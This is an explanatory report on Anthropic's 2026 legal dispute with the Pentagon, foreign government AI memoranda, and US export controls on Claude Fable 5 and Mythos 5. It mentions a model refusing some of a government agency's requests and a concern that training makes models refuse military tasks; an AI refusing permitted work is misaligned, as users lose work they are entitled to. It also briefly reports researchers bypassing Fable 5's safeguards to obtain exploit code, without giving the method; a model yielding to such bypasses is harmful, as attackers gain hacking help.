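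Lin had considered similar incidents and found them much less serious. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation, but the company took no action, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

Katsas's worry applies even if Anthropic cannot access the Pentagon's systems, because a model's training can lead it to refuse tasks, which is a real military risk. But every developer's models carry that risk, and a contract term allowing any lawful use does not remove it. Testing Claude on realistic missions would probably reveal more about the risk than its licence terms would.

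The majority rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supports regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. The 2018 Act normally requires notice before an exclusion, but an agency with an urgent national security reason can exclude a supplier first and hear its objections afterwards. The Pentagon used this urgent procedure, and Anthropic received a decision on reconsideration in early June, three months after the exclusion began.

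Katsas, writing for the majority, said it was up to the President and the defence secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

Henderson read the Act much more narrowly. According to Constantin, she took it to cover suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or manipulate it in a similar way. She argued that Congress was concerned with hostile states, not with a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

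Much of this disagreement is about what "otherwise manipulate" means. The phrase ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in that position as covering only similar acts. On that reading, a published usage policy is not manipulation. But "manipulate" can also mean to control, and Congress wrote "any person" in this Act where the older law has "an adversary". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems better, because the majority's could turn almost any restriction in a software licence into a security risk. The best argument against her reading is the change from "an adversary" to "any person".

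### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different laws. Lin's order cancelled the section 3252 designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. It did not affect the designation under the 2018 Act, which only the D.C. Circuit could review. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and defence contractors can use it in their other business.

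This explains how two officials could contradict each other within a day in early September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together", and Michael then posted that the company "is still a designated supply chain risk". Simona Grossi, a law professor who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, thought the mixed messages could scare off customers, FedScoop reported. Lin has barred the government from carrying out Hegseth's February directive, and Grossi also questioned whether the surviving designation might be a way of doing so.

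The rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech. Both designations relied largely on a memorandum by Michael, yet Lin found retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not. This is partly because Lin was judging a wider set of actions, including the President's post and the boycott, which are difficult to explain as purchasing decisions. The D.C. Circuit was judging only the exclusion of a product from one department's supply chain. But the courts also drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted, and neither has to follow the other. The government's appeal against Lin's March order was on hold at both sides' request until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the appeals court for California agrees with Lin, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

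### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with earlier D.C. Circuit decisions.

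A decision by the D.C. Circuit in another case in August 2026 supports the argument about notice. The Pentagon had labelled Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, a "Chinese military company". According to Lin's order, the court held that the Pentagon should have warned Hesai and let it respond first, unless it could show a particular need for urgency. It would be odd if an American supplier had less protection than a Chinese one. The Pentagon would answer that Anthropic's product was already inside its systems during a war, and that the 2018 Act has its own procedure for urgent cases.

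Full courts rarely grant such requests, which need the agreement of a majority of the active judges. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was undecided when that article appeared on 20 November, and the panel's ruling stands in the meantime.

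Anthropic may gain little military business even if it wins. Michael said in September that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers and expected to finish by the end of the month. A victory would let Anthropic compete for contracts again, but the Pentagon would not have to choose it.

### The best case for each side

A commander planning an operation needs to know in advance that equipment will work. Joel Thayer, a fellow at a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" if it decides which lawful missions its product may support. The commander then has to consider the supplier's opinions when planning. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. The Pentagon can also use the democratic argument for GSA's March draft, that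 voters can remove officials but not executives.

This is a strong case for not depending on Claude, but the Pentagon could have acted on it by ending its contract. Its best argument that the designation was also needed is that other contractors build Claude into their products. Even if the Pentagon had stopped buying from Anthropic, it could still have received the model through a supplier of targeting or logistics software. Lin gave this argument little weight because Michael's memorandum did not mention it and because ordinary purchasing rules can also restrict subcontractors. It still deserves an answer, because those rules are mainly for companies that have behaved badly, and a contractor could have trouble finding every place where it uses Claude.

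The strongest argument for Anthropic is that it acted as an honest supplier should. It told the Pentagon in advance what its product could not safely do, offered to help it leave, and never interfered with an operation. An aircraft engine maker may refuse to certify its engines for a speed at which they might fail, and nobody would call that sabotage. The Pentagon could have put its any-lawful-use requirement in a new contract and let Anthropic lose the competition for it. Instead, it applied a label meant for saboteurs, which frightened customers with no connection to the military.

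Other suppliers also have reason to worry about that label. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Thayer's brief supported the Pentagon. The number of briefs does not show who is right about the law, but the former military leaders who supported Anthropic probably care whether weapons work.

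Anthropic's case is weaker on surveillance than on weapons. It objects to autonomous weapons because of the limits on what Claude can reliably do, which it knows better than the Pentagon does. On surveillance, it objects mostly because it thinks the law allows too much. Many Americans may agree, but that is a policy judgment Anthropic has no special authority to make for the country. It does have the right to decline the work. The Pentagon could respect that right and still keep Claude out of its systems if it had a way to exclude a product from its contractors' work without calling the maker a threat to national security.

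## Agreements with governments outside the United States

While the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems in 2026, other governments were adopting it. Foreign governments buy from American developers and also sign memoranda of understanding with them. A **memorandum of understanding** is a written statement of what two parties intend to do together. It usually has no price, quantity or delivery date, and neither party can sue the other for failing to carry it out.

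English courts enforce an agreement as a contract only if its terms are clear enough and the parties meant to be legally bound. A memorandum described as "not legally binding" fails the second condition, and a promise to "explore" something would probably fail the first. A purchase obliges the supplier to deliver and the buyer to pay, and British law normally requires a public body to hold a competition before making a large purchase. A memorandum involves no payment, so a minister can sign one with a single chosen company without a competition.

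A memorandum can still affect later purchases, because officials who have spent a year on a pilot with one developer will know its product better than its rivals' when they write a tender.

### Three British memoranda

The United Kingdom signed memoranda with three frontier AI developers in 2025, all through its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The first and shortest was the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), which Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, signed with Dario Amodei in February. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, signed the third, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT published in December.

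| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Explore AI tools that help people find government information and services online | Identify uses across government, possibly including justice, defence and education | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer; seek to develop a Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Infrastructure | Explore ways to secure the supply chain for advanced AI | Explore a part in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen for data centres | Support automated laboratories |
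| Security research | Continue joint research with the AI Security Institute | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute | "Priority technical access" to frontier models for the institute |
| Data | Use Anthropic's statistics on how people use its models | No specific terms | Follow data protection law; no personal data without a separate agreement |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

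OpenAI's memorandum covers the most topics but commits the company to the least, because it introduces many of its plans with the words "may include". Google's is the most definite. Under it, British scientists "will receive priority access" to several of the company's research tools, although that promise is no more enforceable than the others.

All three documents leave future purchasing decisions open. Google's adds that the company will gain no advantage or disadvantage in any competition, and that neither side intends to create an organisational conflict of interest. This precaution is sensible because DeepMind may lend engineers to the departments that Google hopes to sell to. Compliance is hard to check, however, because outsiders cannot see what those engineers learn about a department's needs.

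### What followed

Anthropic's memorandum has the clearest result. The company later announced that DSIT had selected it to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant would begin by helping people look for work and training and understand what support they can get, which closely matches the memorandum's first aim.

OpenAI's memorandum is harder to credit with results. DSIT's press release for the signing, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, cited Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to sort public responses to government consultations, but officials were already using it when Kyle signed. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that the Ministry of Justice would give ChatGPT to 2,500 of its staff, but under a separate agreement. OpenAI had also announced Stargate UK, a data centre project with Nvidia and the British company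 Nscale, in September 2025, but it paused the project the following April, blaming energy costs and regulation. The government had no remedy under the memorandum, because OpenAI had only agreed to explore such projects.

Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum, on foundational safety research, with the AI Security Institute itself. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced it on the day DSIT published the main memorandum. There is little public sign of a price for a British version of Gemini for Government.

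The Guardian reported in August 2025 that Kyle and Sam Altman had discussed a much larger deal, which never went beyond discussion, to give every UK resident ChatGPT Plus, the paid version that then cost $20 a month. Its sources put the possible cost at up to £2 billion and said that Kyle had never taken the idea very seriously. For about 69 million people, £2 billion comes to £29 each, while a year's subscription cost roughly £180. The sources must have assumed either that OpenAI would give a discount of more than 80% or that most people would not sign up.

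Critics complained that the OpenAI memorandum was both empty and dangerous. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called it "nebulous and non-committal", and suggested that regulators who depend on OpenAI's tools might come to favour the company. The campaign group Foxglove worried about how valuable the government's data would be to OpenAI. The government maintains that the memorandum binds nobody and does not affect procurement. This addresses the fear of a secret commitment but not the fear of gradual dependence, which requires no commitment. The memorandum also contains no data terms, which left Foxglove's concern to later contracts.

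### Other countries

Australia has followed the British model. The Australian Government (2026) published a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April, under which the two will work together on the goals of Australia's National AI Plan. Other governments have made quite different deals.

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme in which it offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs. In return, each country invests in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, which began in the United States. OpenAI said it would coordinate these deals with the US government. The first deal was for a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, with the first 200 megawatts planned for 2026. The site needs American chips, which the Emirates can import only with US permission.

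Estonia's agreement with OpenAI, announced in February 2025, was for school licences. It was to give pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades access to ChatGPT Edu, a version for education, that September. The national programme was meant to reach about 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers in its first year. OpenAI's announcement did not include a price. A country can cancel school licences more easily than a data centre, but pupils who learn to study with one product may prefer it as adults.

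In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral, covering the forces and several public research bodies. The models run on infrastructure under French control. Mistral's models trail the best American ones, so the ministry has accepted weaker performance in some tasks in exchange for more certain access. It still depends partly on American technology, because Mistral relies on Nvidia's chips.

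### The export controls of June 2026

The French choice looked more prudent five months later, when the United States cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June 2026, and they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse, particularly hacking, and was available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners that defend computer systems.

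On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the requirement also covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.

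Americans lost access too. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said its other models were unaffected.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected cyber defence partners |
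| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Selected US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Selected US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

The legal controls ended on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still coordinating with the government over when its international partners could have Mythos 5, so a foreign defender could be allowed to use the model under export law and still be unable to get it.

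### Whether the controls were justified

The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests.

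Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the problem as minor, but its claim is specific enough for others to check. The department's letter gave the company no details of the threat. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. The best argument for the department is that underestimating the threat could have been much worse than overestimating it. If the bypass had exposed Mythos 5's full hacking abilities, attackers could have used them while officials were still studying the evidence.

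The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. When a customer in London asks Claude a question, the answer goes to London but the model stays on its server. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the customer received no source code or technology. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The question is unsettled, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but there is little public sign that a court decided the point before the controls ended.

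Ten days after Trump signed the June order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department used a different law to require a licence. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). A foreign government that had relied on the order's voluntary wording would have misjudged its position.

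### How Britain fared

Britain asked for an exemption from the ban and did not get one. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* cited a Telegraph report that a source close to Trump had put the chance of an exemption at zero. The Next Web article also described hospitals, financial firms and government researchers losing tools they had built into their work. Some surely did, but few could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been available for only three days, and most could have gone back to the older Claude models they had been using that week. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious for the defenders who had it, because they had no equal substitute.

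The practical damage was therefore probably small, but the political effect was larger because the United States had shown that it could withdraw a model from a close ally within hours. The New Statesman (2026) argued at the time that Britain was still better placed than the European Union, because its membership of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance would put it in the top group if Washington ranked its allies, and its AI Security Institute gave it further influence.

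Events since then only partly support that argument, because being in the Five Eyes did not put Britain clearly ahead of the EU. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, said the company had bypassed the institute for the first time. That same week Anthropic gave the older Mythos 5 to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

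Anthropic broke no promise to Britain in doing this, because its memorandum provides for continued research with the institute but not for access to models before release. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, in which the two countries agreed to advance the partnership between their testing bodies, also gave the British government little protection. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

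Later that month, it became public that the White House had asked for American officials to review new models before other governments did. Stan reported that an official had told Politico this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". Yet the British institute had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the week of its release in early September. Either American officials had already finished reviewing Astra, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

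On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its early access after all. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had lobbied for this. The institute's expertise probably helped, since American developers and officials also benefit from its findings. Narayan said he was "very confident" of testing the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

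### Dependence on another state

This risk differs from ordinary vendor lock-in because a foreign government that is free to change supplier can still lose access. If Britain moved from Claude to ChatGPT, it would gain some protection against Anthropic's prices and failures but none against restrictions by the US government. On the day Washington allowed the limited return of Mythos 5, another American developer released its new models, at the government's request, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, as Mayer Brown noted.

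A better contract would not solve the problem either. A British department can negotiate refunds and notice periods, but an American company will obey an American export order whatever the contract requires. Storing data in Britain protects it from some risks but does not secure access to the model. Even a data centre in Britain might not be enough, since the June letter covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it.

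Members of the House of Lords raised the issue four days after the controls began. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records one peer asking whether growing dependence on American companies in health, education and security was a "critical vulnerability". Another defended the United States, saying it had used the powers it had to act on a security flaw, and that American companies had lost access too. A third wanted the AI Security Institute to have legal power to stop a dangerous release. The institute had tested both models before Anthropic released them and, according to this peer, had found ways around their safeguards.

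The minister replied that the government was investing £500 million in British AI companies and £1.1 billion in a plan for AI hardware. She defined sovereignty as "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", meaning that Britain should make things other countries cannot do without. She preferred to leave AI risks to each industry's existing regulators. Kendall had acknowledged the danger in a speech before the controls, warning against being left at AI's "mercy and whim", according to The European's *Britain must shape AI future*.

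Leverage of this kind could work, but it would take time. If American developers needed a British chip, the US government would have a reason to hesitate before cutting Britain off, but no such chip exists yet on the necessary scale. Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies and needed to fund its start-ups better and build more of its own technology.

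Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed a more direct remedy in the same debate, saying the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". No foreign government could switch it off, but a model built on that budget would be far less capable than Fable 5. It might still be good enough to summarise documents or answer questions about benefits, which is most of what departments have asked for so far. It would be much less useful for finding flaws in the health service's software before an attacker does.

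Open-weight models offer a cheaper version of the same protection, because a government can keep running one it has downloaded. Tarassenko ruled out the Chinese ones on security grounds, although running a model on isolated British computers would reduce some of the risk. For ordinary office work, a department could also fall back on an older model, as most of Anthropic's customers did in June. That would work only if the next order, like the June letter, covered only the newest models.

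## Does government work show that a company serves the national interest?

When the United States cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic complied at once, although doing so hurt its customers at home and abroad. So an American developer obeys American law even when the consequences are damaging. Companies and officials often make the broader claim that developers who work with the government share the country's aims. That claim is easier to judge if we know what they mean by the national interest.

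### Four meanings

"The national interest" can mean the policy of the government in office, the security of the state, the welfare of the public, or the constitution and the rights it protects. A model that finds flaws in hospital software probably serves both security and welfare. But a surveillance programme can make the state safer while reducing its citizens' freedom, and a president's policy can leave everyone worse off.

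Officials presented the one-dollar deals largely as support for government policy. GSA said Anthropic's offer directly supported the White House's AI Action Plan, a strategy released in July 2025. Its purchasing chief, Josh Gruenbaum, spoke of meeting "the priorities laid out in President Trump's AI Action Plan". In GSA's announcements of the other offers, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was delivering on the plan, and Elon Musk thanked Trump and his administration. GSA also appealed to public welfare, promising better results for taxpayers.

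Anthropic has described the same government ties in two ways. In August 2025, it listed its new advisory council, its Pentagon agreement and its $1 offer as signs of its "commitment to U.S. AI leadership". In October, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) put all three under the heading "Our alignment with the Trump administration on key areas of AI policy". Amodei noted that the council included senior officials from Trump's first term.

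The change came because the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused the company of making "woke AI", as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* explained. In the same statement, Amodei defended his opposition to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1. A company can clearly disagree with a policy without being disloyal to the country, just as nearly every senator did in opposing the ban.

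By February 2026 Amodei was basing his argument on both security and rights. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was of existential importance for defending democracies, but that in some cases it could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". Trump replied by accusing Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The Constitution is relevant both to the President's command of the armed forces, which Trump had in mind, and to citizens' freedom from mass surveillance, which Amodei had in mind.

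Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tends to equate the country's security with his department's judgment. When the federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, he posted that the department "does what is right for the Country and our Warriors", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

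### The argument, step by step

Few people set out the full argument from government work to the national interest, but it usually runs like this:

1. A national lead in AI benefits the country.
2. Government adoption and expert advice advance that lead.
3. A company that supplies them therefore shares the country's aims.

There is a good security case for wanting a lead in AI. A country with the best models can find the flaws in its own software before an attacker does, and no foreign government can switch those models off. Anthropic's head of national security spoke about American leadership to a Senate subcommittee (Chhabra (2025), *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). But people who agree on the lead can still disagree about how to keep it. The administration, which also believed in American leadership, had imposed limits on an Anthropic model. In June 2026 more than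 30 people from industry and universities asked it to lift them, citing international competition and the need to fix vulnerable networks (Kelley (2026), *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*).

A lead also has drawbacks. A rival that expects the United States to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI may be tempted to attack first. Companies in a race have less time to test their models. The profits may go mostly to shareholders, while other people lose work. The premise is therefore plausible for security and less certain for public welfare. It has no bearing on rights, since a government could use a superior model to protect or violate them.

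The most convincing examples of adoption come from specialised work. Anthropic said in August 2025 that it had deployed Claude to 10,000 scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and does much other research. In June 2026 parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, just as the Five Eyes intelligence alliance was warning that such models could soon speed up both cyberattacks and defence (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Losing such a tool could do real harm. Former officials can also tell developers what an agency needs, which saves both sides time.

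The benefit to the country's lead over China is less clear when a civil servant uses a chatbot to summarise a report, because that lead depends mainly on chips, electricity, researchers and private demand. Developers seem to agree. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed federal adoption, but called strict export controls and transparency standards the crucial next steps. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that the "real risk" to American leadership was letting Chinese data centres fill with American chips.

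The last step is the weakest, because a company can help a country reach a goal without sharing it. CSET, in a brief on how governments and companies can show their intentions, warns that AI companies' motivations "may diverge from those of the state in which they are headquartered". Their aims probably do converge to some extent over time, since a developer that works with agencies for years hires people with security clearances, learns what officials worry about, and may come to worry about it too.

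The developers' behaviour is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all offered their models for about a dollar or less and signed Pentagon agreements with the same ceiling. They then disagreed over whether the Pentagon could use their models for any lawful purpose. If the earlier deals showed that all four shared the country's aims, those aims must have been too vague to settle the most important question that followed.

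People also tend to use the argument to suggest that a company agrees with the administration, or that the public can trust it with their data. Neither claim follows from the argument's premises, which concern security and economic strength.

### Costly signals

An act is good evidence of a company's commitment only if a company without that commitment would probably not do it. Game theorists call such an act a costly signal. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* explains that people who care less about an issue will not make the sacrifice, so those who make it show that they care more.

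Suppose an act costs a company *c* and brings in business worth *b*, and a committed company also values the national goal at *v*. An uncommitted company will act if *b* is greater than *c*, and a committed one will act if *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. The act is therefore evidence of commitment only when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *v*. Even an expensive act is not evidence of commitment if the company expects to earn more from it than it spends.

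Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 companies are committed to the national interest and 100 are not. If 95 of the committed companies and 90 of the others would offer their product to the government for $1, then 51% of the companies making the offer are committed, barely more than the 50% in the whole group. If 50 of the committed companies and 10 of the others would refuse a contract under threat, then 83% of those refusing are committed.

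An advisory council costs little, and its members bring knowledge and contacts that any company new to defence work would want. CSET describes a signal called "tying hands", a public commitment that is embarrassing to break. Anthropic's council could have worked this way if the company had promised to publish its advice or to explain any decision to reject it. It promised neither, so the council shows an interest in government business but is weak evidence of anything else.

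Charging the government $1 costs a developer money, because the developer has to pay for the computing. But this is close to what CSET calls a reducible cost, which the sender of a signal pays at the start and can recover later. OpenAI and Anthropic began charging for usage after about a year. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests looking at how a community uses a signal as well as at its literal meaning. By late September 2025 all four developers had made such an offer, so a price near zero had become the normal way into the federal market, and a developer that declined to offer one would have stood out more than one that did.

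Anthropic's later offer to the Pentagon is more informative. On 5 March 2026, after the Pentagon had excluded the company, Amodei promised to supply models "at nominal cost", with engineers to support them, for as long as the transition required (*Where things stand with the Department of War*, 2026). Anthropic could expect much less future business from a customer that was expelling it. But it still had something to gain, because it hoped for a settlement and was about to ask a court to see it as the reasonable party.

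A military contract pays the company, so it normally shows only that the company was willing to do the work. Keeping one would have shown more in 2018, when a developer that did so risked losing staff it badly needed. That year, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google did not renew the contract. By 2025 four leading developers had signed military contracts within weeks of each other, so the risk was evidently smaller.

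**A refused contract** is the best evidence of the four. Hegseth had warned Amodei two days earlier that refusing would have consequences, including a designation that could drive away other customers. Most companies that cared only about revenue would have accepted the term, as Anthropic's competitors did. Those competitors may also have acted on principle, because someone can sincerely believe elected officials should decide how to use a lawful weapon. Their acceptance is weak evidence of their motives because they could have held that belief or simply wanted the contract.

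Even a refusal that harms a company does not reveal its motive. Anthropic may have cared about Americans' rights, its reputation among safety-minded staff and customers, or keeping control of its product. Its offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier is evidence against the last of these, because a company that wanted power over military decisions would have tried to keep the military dependent on it. Anthropic may also have expected Hegseth to back down, in which case it was accepting a smaller risk than the one that materialised.

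Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had also given up "several hundred million dollars" in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is more than the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the policy also benefits the company commercially by making it harder for Chinese competitors to study Claude. Anthropic's support for chip export controls is weaker evidence, because Nvidia bears most of their cost and Anthropic's rivals bear some of the rest.

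Declarations of loyalty are the weakest evidence that a company serves the national interest. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* starts from the problem that people discount statements from a speaker they know has a reason to mislead. Amodei made his October 2025 statement after an official had attacked his company. His March 2026 statement, which apologised for the tone of a leaked memo, came the day after Anthropic received its designation. Techdirt covered the March statement in an article titled *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026). Amodei may have been sincere, but the statements are weak evidence of it because a company under the same pressure would have written much the same either way.

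Punishing companies for refusing government demands makes these signals harder to interpret in future. Anthropic argued in its October petition that the appeals court's ruling leaves American companies open to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other developers believe this, some will accept terms they object to. Accepting a contract will then be even weaker evidence that a developer agrees with its terms. Refusals will be stronger evidence of conviction, but there may be fewer of them.

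### A $200 million ceiling and $17 billion in revenue

The size of a contract affects what it can show. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in November. The Pentagon could have paid it at most $200 million under the 2025 agreement, an amount the company takes in about every 26 hours at that rate. But the agreement was to last two years, and Anthropic was much smaller when it signed.

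| Part of the ceiling | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, $200 million | Revenue in the third quarter of 2026, $17 billion | 1.2% |
| One quarter's share, $25 million | The same quarter's revenue | 0.15% |
| One year's share, $100 million | Yearly rate of revenue in October 2025, $7 billion | 1.4% |
| One year's share, $100 million | Yearly rate nine months earlier, $1 billion | 10% |

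The agreement dates from July 2025, when its yearly value was probably between 1.4% and 10% of Anthropic's revenue. That was worth having, but the company did not depend on it. Actual payments may also have been far below the agreement's ceiling.

These percentages make it less likely that Anthropic took the work just for the fee, but they understate what refusal could cost the company. Anthropic also sells to the military through contractors, and to banks and manufacturers that may take a Pentagon contract as a sign of quality. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the full set of measures against it could eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers. Anthropic had reason to give a high estimate because it was asking the court for protection from those measures. Still, the several billion dollars it feared losing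 in 2026 far exceeded the value of the contract.

The comparison with revenue also doesn't measure what the models are worth to the government. A tool that analysts use every day can cost less than software that nobody uses.

### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic's case suggests that government ties are not enough to show that a company serves the national interest. By the autumn of 2025 it had the council, the discount and the contract. In December Amodei met administration officials and senators of both parties to repair relations with the White House. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, identified "winning the AI race" as a goal that the company shared with Trump. Less than three months later, Trump called Anthropic a radical left company that was endangering American troops.

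Anthropic had kept the same two limits throughout. The most likely explanation is that the ties reflected only whether the company was useful and willing to sell. They mattered little once the administration wanted something the company would not sell.

GSA's statements changed just as quickly. In August 2025 its acting head, Michael Rigas, called the Anthropic deal "proof that the United States is setting the standard" for government use of AI. On the day of the ban, GSA removed Claude from its shared platform and announced that it "stands with the President in rejecting attempts to politicize" national security work. In October 2026 it signed a larger agreement with Anthropic. GSA had to follow the President's order and then the court's, so none of this necessarily reflects its own opinion of the company. But an agency's praise for a supplier is therefore a poor guide to what the agency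 will say six months later.

Other officials kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute. Senior White House staff met Amodei on 17 April to discuss Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the company described the talks as productive. Anthropic also told the court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said "everybody wants" it, FedScoop reported. Meanwhile, the administration's official position hardened. A 5 June directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products, according to Chatham House.

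These purchases show that many officials found Claude useful and did not consider it dangerous for their purposes. Like the first ones, they do not show that Anthropic shares the country's aims. An office that drafts letters needs less assurance than a unit that plans air strikes, so the Pentagon's objection to Claude is consistent with the communications regulator's decision to buy it. The NSA's use of Mythos is harder to explain, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon. An agency can safely use a product from a supplier it distrusts if it tests the product and isolates it from other systems. But if those precautions were enough for the NSA, they might have been enough elsewhere in the department.

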